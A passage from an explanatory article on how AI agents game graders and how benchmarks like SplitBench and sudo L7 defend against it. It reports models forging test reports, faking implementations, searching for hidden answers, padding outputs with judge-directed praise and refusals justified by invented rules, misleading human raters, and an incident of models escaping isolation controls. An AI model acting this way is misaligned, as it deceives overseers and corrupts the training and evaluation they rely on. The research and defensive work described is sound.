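Of the 22 tasks that did not convert, 14 did not fit SplitBench's design. Three required the agent to leave a service running, which SplitBench can't collect as a set of files. Four set a speed target, and a time measured inside a container that the agent's code controls isn't reliable. The other seven needed special privileges or left their results in places SplitBench doesn't collect from. The remaining eight failed for practical reasons, such as size or an official solution that didn't pass the task's tests.

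The conversions also make a large exception for *regression tests*, which check that a change hasn't broken existing features. A DeepSWE task may have thousands of these, and rewriting them all would take a lot of work. So in 87 of the 112 converted DeepSWE tasks, SplitBench accepts the original test program's reports on these tests. An agent can't pass by forging these reports alone, because the judge still compares values for the new feature. But an agent that adds the feature and breaks something else could forge the reports to hide the damage.

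To check that the conversions kept the original standard, Houlamy and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol attempt the tasks, then gave the same finished work to both graders. The verdicts matched in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons (98.7%). In five of the 18 disagreements, the original tests crashed and the original grader counted them as passed. In another twelve, the agent changed or added test files, which only the original grader used. The last disagreement involved a program whose behaviour varied from run to run.

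The comparison leaves out some failures. In two conversions, SplitBench rejected seven submissions because they contained a type of file link that it should have accepted. Agreement with the original grader also doesn't show whether the original was right, because a faithful conversion keeps the original tests' false passes and false failures.

SplitBench didn't make the tasks much harder. In two rounds, Sonnet passed 121 and 120 of the 180 tasks with the original setup, and 118 and 125 with SplitBench. GPT passed 142 both times with the original setup, and 140 and 134 with SplitBench. The median working time per attempt rose by five seconds for Sonnet and one second for GPT.

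### What the attacks showed

During conversion, the agents prepared 429 attacks on the grading. The original graders accepted 230 of them and SplitBench accepted none. SplitBench's zero is partly due to selection, because Houlamy and colleagues admitted a conversion only if it rejected every attack prepared for it. The 230 accepted attacks are better evidence, since they show that more than half of these task-specific attacks worked on graders that developers already use.

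A harder test came afterwards. Houlamy and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 to get a passing verdict without solving the task, and gave it one attempt per task at each of two levels of knowledge. With limited knowledge, it had only a description of SplitBench. With full knowledge, it could also read the adapter and the judge's code, but not the expected answers. The model's own safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts. The others ended as follows:

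| Result | Limited knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 117 | 126 |
| Passed through weak tests | 14 | 33 |
| Passed with public answers | 7 | 5 |
| Passed with a faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed through a conversion error | 1 | 1 |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench itself | 0 | 0 |
| **Completed attempts** | **139** | **168** |

With full knowledge, 42 of 168 attempts (25%) passed without solving the task. This figure is not directly comparable to the 63.1% that Zeng and colleagues found after hardening, because the tasks and attacking models differed and their attackers could read the whole grader, which can include expected values. The SplitBench attacker also had only one attempt per task and level of knowledge, while an agent in training might attempt a task many times. Against the hardened graders, an attacker that had read the code succeeded in 63.1% of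 single attempts, but broke 71.6% of tasks at least once in three attempts.

### The passes that remained

Weak tests account for 33 of the 42 passes with full knowledge. In one task, the agent had to count the tokens (word fragments) in a dataset and write the number to a file. The test checked only whether the right number appeared in the file, so one attempt passed by listing every number below ten million. In another task, a test that should have compared two full images accepted a single-pixel image. Across both levels of knowledge, Houlamy and colleagues found such weaknesses in 34 of the 180 tasks.

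These passes are gaming, because the judge applied the criterion exactly as the task's author wrote it. When the original graders scored the same work, they accepted 40 of the 47 submissions that had passed SplitBench through weak tests. They rejected the other seven for reasons unrelated to the attack.

In five more passes, the model used public answers that it remembered from training or found online. SplitBench can keep its own copy of an answer secret, but both benchmarks had already published their tests.

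The three faked implementations were possible because the adapter has to load the agent's code to run it. In one task, the agent had to add statistical calculations to a library. The submitted code passed the test inputs to another library that could already do them, so it returned the right values without implementing the calculations. In the other two cases, the agent's code took over part of the adapter and supplied the responses needed to pass the judge's checks. Those responses were simple outcomes, such as an error or a blocked call, which the attacker could work out from the task and the judge's code.

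The original graders rejected all three, but only because the attacker had designed its code for SplitBench's adapter. Houlamy and colleagues argue that an attack designed for the original graders would have been easier, since the agent's code could simply report a pass to them. Hiding the adapter's code would make attacks on it harder to write but wouldn't prevent them. The judge receives only the values the program returns, so only stricter tests could reject these submissions automatically.

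A person could also find the faked implementations by reading the agent's transcript or submitted code. Houlamy and colleagues recommend such reviews but advise against letting an automated monitor change the verdict, because the agent writes much of what the monitor reads and might mislead it.

The one conversion error in the full-knowledge test was a comment in a judge's code that revealed the best chess move. The AI reviewer had missed it. An error in another conversion let an attacker with limited knowledge pass without a working server. Anyone who read the files carefully could have seen both errors, so Houlamy and colleagues advise developers to either attack every converted task in this way or have a person check each one.

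### Permitted services and broken isolation

Many tasks require some internet access, for example to download a software package. SplitBench sends this traffic through a program that allows connections only to listed sites. The program can detect which site the agent contacts but not what the agent does there, so an agent allowed to install a library from a code-hosting site can also search that site for the official fix.

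Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that had to work out which records in a telephone company's data referred to the same customer. The agent found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them into the required format. The grader ran in isolation and all ten tests accepted correct results, so the agent received full marks.

An agent can also use a permitted service to pass information from one episode to the next. The reset deletes the agent's container, but not files the agent has stored on an external server. Even an agent that optimizes only for reward within the current episode can gain by reading notes it finds there. SplitBench closes one such route by blocking the file storage and web search that model providers offer alongside their models. Checking each request instead of each destination would close more routes, but would require the trusted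 software to inspect encrypted traffic.

All of this assumes that the agent cannot break out of its container. Containers on one machine share the core of its operating system, and an agent that exploited a flaw in it could reach the judge and the expected answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* reports that in July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

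The SplitBench attacks do not test the risk of container escape, because the attacker was told not to try it. Running each container in its own virtual machine would make escape harder. It would not replace split verification, because most attacks on graders use only the access that the benchmark gives the agent. For example, a program could rewrite its own test report just as well inside a virtual machine.

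### Agents that search when there is nothing to find

Even when an agent can't reach the answers, it may still look for them. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models 20 tasks from three large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. The models could read files but not change them, and had no internet access. Gui also removed later versions of the code from each project's history, so the official fix wasn't in the container. Eight models and a baseline, Claude Opus 4.8, attempted each task three times.

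Nearly every model searched for the answer anyway. Typically, a model made an honest attempt first and started searching when it got stuck. Some looked for later versions in the project's history, some examined the raw storage where deleted versions can survive, and some searched the rest of the disk or tested whether they really had no internet access. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the repair might still be somewhere in the project's files. After several searches found nothing, it went back to planning its own solution.

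More of the models tended to search on harder tasks. No model searched in two of the simplest tasks, correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a file-type label. Gui recorded only one suspicious pattern for Claude Opus 4.8, which inspected installed packages during a task about a failed build. Gui considered this ordinary work.

These results measure attempts, not successful cheating. They probably include some innocent behaviour, since Gui puts listing the installed libraries in the most serious category, and a programmer might do that for good reasons. Gui believes the models learned to search in training environments where the answer was often available. That would explain the pattern, but the study did not compare models trained with and without such leaks.

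If the explanation is right, isolating the grader would stop training from rewarding further successful searches, but it might not remove the habit of searching. An agent that searches, finds nothing and then solves the task honestly still gets the full reward, so a reward based only on the finished work doesn't discourage searching.

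## What if the grader has to read what the agent wrote?

Suppose a user asks an agent whether a public software library could safely replace an old date parser, and the agent writes a two-page recommendation. A trusted judge outside the agent's container would have no expected values to compare it with, so a person or another model has to read it, and anything in the text that can inform that reader can also mislead them.

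Isolation can still keep the agent away from the grading instructions and the recorded verdict, but the grader has to read the agent's text because that text is the work being graded. The text therefore affects the score both through its quality and by swaying the grader's judgement.

### Why decoupled approval does not help

Drawing the rated action separately does not help, because a persuasive proposal sways the approver whether or not the agent carries it out. Let $b(k)$ be the amount by which reading proposal $k$ raises its rating above the approval it deserves. The average update then gains the term

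$$\mathbb{E}\big[b(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]=\sum_k b(k)\,\nabla\pi(k\mid s)=\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[b(k)].$$

This term pushes the policy towards the proposals that most inflate their own ratings because, unlike the offset from a tampering button, it does not average out to zero. Decoupling may make the problem worse, since an approver who can't see a proposal's results has to rely more on what the proposal claims they will be.

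### How training on approval misled people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on people. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. The rewards imitated human judgement. For programs, the reward was for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

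People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. Training barely changed how often the work was correct, but people approved the answers 6 to 9 percentage points more often and the programs 14 points more often. In one version of the question task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 points.

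Nobody had specifically rewarded deception, but the first model learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and the second wrote programs that were harder to read and had fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. More time would probably have helped the evaluators, but developers have people approve work instead of checking it fully in order to save time.

### How wording sways model graders

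Model graders can read far more than people can, but wording affects them too. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive sentences to wrong math solutions, such as flattery or appeals to authority. All 14 models they tested gave higher scores in at least some cases. The largest average increase they report for a single technique was 8%, when GPT-3.5's average score on one set of problems rose from 3.88 to 4.19 out of 5. Some techniques backfired. For example, claiming that most people agreed with the solution lowered GPT-4o's scores on all six sets.

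These shifts are small, and the models are old. But many training methods compare several attempts at the same problem, so if the attempts are otherwise equally good, a small, consistent bonus for flattery determines which one training reinforces.

False claims about the work mislead a judge more than confident wording does. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) describes an experiment on 800 recorded runs of agents using websites. A model rewrote the agents' stated reasoning and left their actions and screenshots unchanged. In one run, the agent had clicked on 31 March instead of 30 March. The judge changed its verdict from failure to success when the rewritten reasoning claimed that the date was right, although the record still showed the wrong click. Inventing progress in this way raised GPT-4o's rate of false passes from about 29% to 56%. Confident wording without false claims typically added 5 to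 10 points.

A judge with tools to check such claims can still be swayed by a false one. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four judges, including Claude Opus 4.7, tools to run code, query databases and inspect files. They then added a false note saying that an expert had reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict to the judge's. With this note, a judge reversed up to 40% of the verdicts it otherwise got right. In 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' reversals, the judge investigated, stated the correct conclusion and then deferred to the note.

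An agent would usually have less influence than this. The note had about half the effect when Brown and colleagues placed it among the agent's own messages. On four of the five sets of tasks, false claims of success, which an agent would want to make, also overturned fewer correct verdicts than false claims of failure. But the note was a fixed sentence, whereas an agent in training can try many thousands of wordings and keep those that work.

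### Which weaknesses training finds

Testing a judge with known tricks shows which ones it accepts, but a model can learn a trick only if it sometimes produces it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a measure they call *exposure*. If the model writes $N$ answers per training step, produces a certain pattern with probability $p$, and the judge wrongly accepts that pattern with probability $\mathrm{FP}$, then

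$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot p \cdot \mathrm{FP}.$$

This is the expected number of wrongly rewarded answers per step. For example, with 256 answers per step, a pattern that the model produces 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. A pattern that the model produces 1% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of 2.3. The model should therefore learn the first pattern sooner, even though the judge is more likely to accept the second when it appears.

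Lyu and colleagues tested this on a small model learning mathematics from model judges. The patterns were 14 kinds of answer with no mathematical content that some judges accept as correct. The model began to exploit its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. A prediction based on the judge's error rate alone would have been right in six of the 12. In four more runs, a simple rule rejected one of the patterns, and the model exploited another instead.

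Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. When the method compares eight answers, of which a share $q$ get a reward, the weight on each rewarded answer is

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

If a trick is the only one of the eight answers in its group to earn a reward, its weight is 2.5, compared with 0.5 if six of them earn a reward. On a problem the model can't yet solve, there may be no honest answers that earn a reward and so lower the trick's weight.

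The untrained model produced these patterns in only 19 of about 175,000 answers, so Lyu and colleagues had to plant examples in its earlier training. Without planted examples, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. One judge almost never accepted the patterns, and no model learned to exploit it. However, all these judges had a reference answer, which a judge of a written recommendation would lack.

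### When a second judge is fooled too

Developers might try to detect such exploitation by scoring the finished model with a stronger judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show how this can fail. They trained small judges to imitate a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained other models on the small judges' scores. When the small judges scored answers without reasoning first, their scores kept rising while the larger model's eventually fell, which revealed the exploitation.

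When the small judges reasoned before scoring, the larger model's scores rose as well, so training appeared to have succeeded. But one of the trained models, with 8 billion parameters, had started refusing users' requests and adding text meant for the judge, including praise for its own answer and invented rules that justified the refusal. Liu and colleagues found this strategy in all of the roughly 100 outputs they inspected.

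The judge's prompt already contained rules and special markers against such text, and several further changes to the prompt didn't help. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in the training. On a standard creative writing test, GPT-4.1 preferred this model's outputs to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. A second model judge may therefore share the first one's weaknesses, so developers also need people to read some of the outputs.

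### Hiding the agent's commentary

One way to reduce the agent's influence is to show the grader the product without the agent's account of it. For instance, a grader could read a repaired program but not the agent's message describing the repair.

In *Gaming the Judge*, removing the agents' reasoning from honest runs lowered the share of real successes that judges recognised by up to 13 percentage points, probably because some actions are hard to interpret without an explanation. Hiding the commentary also means that nobody checks whether it is true, although users will rely on it. Even when the grader sees only a program, the comments and names in the code can still persuade it. The grader has to read a written recommendation, because the text is itself the product.

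### Marking the agent's text as data

A designer can put the agent's text between markers and tell the grader to judge that text but never follow instructions in it. The designer can also warn the grader not to trust claims it hasn't checked. In *Gaming the Judge*, such a warning reduced the increase in GPT-4o's false passes from 27 points to 18, and the increase for Claude Sonnet 4 from 7.5 to 3. Hwang and colleagues found that telling a judge to ignore persuasion weakened some techniques but not others. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning tended to make the bias worse, because the persuasive language ended up in the explanation.

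Brown and colleagues tested four measures on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their false note always contradicted the judge's original verdict, so it could also correct a wrong verdict.

| Measure | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Warning that earlier reviews may be unreliable | 5% | 12% |
| Requirement to cite evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
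| Guidance based on the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Second check of verdicts of failure | 16% | 29% |

The warning worked best, but it also removed more than half of the corrections. That loss is smaller than it looks, because only about a third of the corrections came from better investigation. The 5% figure is probably optimistic, since Brown and colleagues wrote the warning knowing what kind of note the judge would see. In a broader comparison of eight defences against 15 attacks, *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that no single defence offered the best balance of robustness, usefulness and cost.

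### Safeguards in the sudo L7 benchmark

*sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that combines several of these measures. Its 60 software tasks have loosely worded requests, such as "Make this faster". The right response may be a change to the code, a plan, or an explanation of why the obvious change would cause trouble, so no single set of tests could recognise every good answer. Instead, an experienced engineer writes criteria for each task, typically about 22, and notes on the relevant facts about the code.

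The grader, a model called GPT-6 Sol, reads the record of the agent's work, inspects and runs the code, and gives a verdict with evidence on each criterion. For 44 of the tasks, automatic checks, usually the project's own tests, run first. Their output goes to the grader as evidence and doesn't determine the score. If the agent has weakened a test, the grader can see the change alongside the result.

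Grading takes place in the agent's own container, which makes these safeguards necessary:

| Risk | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| The agent reads the criteria | The criteria enter the container only after the agent stops |
| Test output imitates the grading instructions | Tags mark the output as data |
| The agent leaves instructions for the grader in project files | The grader ignores such files |
| The agent leaves programs running | The benchmark stops them before grading |
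| The agent hides some of its changes | The benchmark records changes without relying on the project's settings |
| The agent forges a grade | The benchmark takes the grade from the grader's own output and checks that the grader program is unaltered |

Most of these measures protect the grader's files and programs. Only the tags and the rule about project files deal with text that might influence the grader, and neither stops the agent from making a plausible false claim in its final report.

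The criteria count the agent's report as part of its work. Of the 1,287 criteria, 90 concern truthful reporting, and an agent fails the whole attempt if it misses any one of 66 of those. In one task, the agent had to make the fraud labels in a dataset trustworthy. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired more than Claude Sonnet 5.5 did, but it began its report with "I've fixed the fraud labeling" while known problems remained, and it failed. A grader that never saw the report could not have penalised this false claim. Showing the grader the report gives the agent a chance to mislead it, but also makes overstatement risky if the grader checks the facts.

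Heiner and colleagues don't measure how much the safeguards help. They did compare three models with software engineers. Each model agreed with one engineer on 85% to 86% of 293 verdicts, and a second engineer agreed with the first on 85%. But they did not test GPT-6 Sol, and when all the model graders agreed, both engineers saw the shared verdict before giving their own. The engineers may have deferred to it, much as Brown and colleagues' judges deferred to a note. Agreement on ordinary attempts is also weak evidence of how well this grader would judge work from a model trained to satisfy it.

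### Restricting the answer to a list

The strictest way to limit persuasion is to prevent the agent from writing its own arguments. Armstrong and O'Rourke's *low-bandwidth oracle* can only choose from a list of answers that its designers consider safe to read. For the date parser, the list might be "replace it", "keep it" and "replace it after fixing time zones". A choice among three answers carries at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits of information.

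The reward comes from what happens afterwards. In one of their examples, the oracle names the company whose shares it expects to do best over the next week. If the company comes in at rank $r$, the reward is

$$R = \frac{|L|-r}{|L|-1},$$

which is 1 for the best performer and 0 for the worst. Unlike the counterfactual oracle, this one earns its reward after people have read its answer, so it may gain by naming a company whose price will rise because of the announcement. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which announcing an answer doesn't change which answer is best.

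Some outcomes are hard to score on their own. If the oracle recommends a research project from a list, its users may not know how much success to expect. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding that project and another picked at random from the list, then rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice turned out. Users can compare the two subjectively, but they have to fund twice as many projects.

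Short answers can also add up to a long message. Suppose designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask two oracles for half of the answer each. This is safe only if they can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second. Otherwise the two halves could form a harmful message that neither oracle could have sent alone. An oracle that optimises its reward over several questions could build such a message by itself, so each oracle has to be myopic, meaning that it optimises only the reward for its current answer.

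The main drawback is losing the explanation. A user who reads only "keep it" doesn't learn which dates would break and has no argument to check. A grader can't judge the reasoning behind the choice either, so the score has to depend on the outcome.

### Judging by simulated outcomes

A grader who waits for the outcome is harder to fool with a confident recommendation. If the user replaces the parser and invoices go out with the wrong dates, the grader can see that the advice was bad. But the outcome is also a state the agent has influenced. In the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, judging each action by itself had prevented the hidden signal, and scoring actions by their results brought it back.

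In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to combine the advantages of both. After a conversation with the agent, a real or simulated user makes a decision. A separate world model then simulates the consequences, and an evaluator gives feedback after seeing them. The designer leaves the conversation out of the world model's input so that the simulation doesn't treat the agent's statements as evidence about the world.

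Let $z$ be the user's state of mind after the conversation, and let $U(s,z)$ be the benefit the user can expect if the true state of the world is $s$ and they act on $z$. Feedback given straight after the conversation reflects

$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big],$$

where $b(\cdot\mid z)$ is what the user now believes about the world. Feedback after a simulated outcome reflects

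$$V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P_W}\big[U(s,z)\big],$$

where $P_W$ is the simulator's estimate. In both cases the agent can change $z$, and with it what the user does. Only in the first can it also change the beliefs that determine the score.

Suppose a customer needs an 8K television, and one set has a 20% chance of being 8K. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If a chatbot persuades the customer that the chance is 90%, the customer buys the set and expects a benefit of $0.9-0.1=0.8$. The simulated outcome is worth $0.2-0.8=-0.6$ on average. An honest answer leads to no purchase and scores 0, so exaggerating earns more than honesty under immediate feedback but less under hindsight feedback, which uses the simulated outcome.

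Liang and colleagues trained some shopping chatbots on immediate ratings and others with simulated outcomes, using a language model as the customer, the evaluator and the simulator. In one comparison, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings averaged a rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the true benefit to customers averaged −0.71. The chatbot trained with simulated outcomes had a lower rating, 0.41, but a higher benefit, 0.18. The benefit was still positive, at 0.12, when the simulator was the weaker model being trained.

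They then tested two other chatbots, one trained each way, on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regretted decisions | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both chatbots at first, so their immediate ratings could not have shown which one was misleading them.

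The simulation also has to run far enough ahead. If each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, and rewards span a range of $D$, then stopping after $N$ steps changes the estimated difference between two policies by at most $\gamma^{N+1}D/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $N=20$, this bound is about 11% of the largest possible difference.

Even when the evaluator grades with hindsight, the agent can raise its score by steering customers towards products that the simulator overrates. An evaluator who remembers the conversation may also be lenient because it was pleasant.

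The method suits the shopping task because the outcome depends mostly on whether a product has a certain feature, which the simulator can estimate without reading the chatbot's claims. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of events would need more elaborate simulations. The method is also harder to apply when the agent makes something new. To predict how a rewritten date parser will behave, the simulator has to read or run the agent's code, so the agent can influence it as it could any other grader that examines its work.
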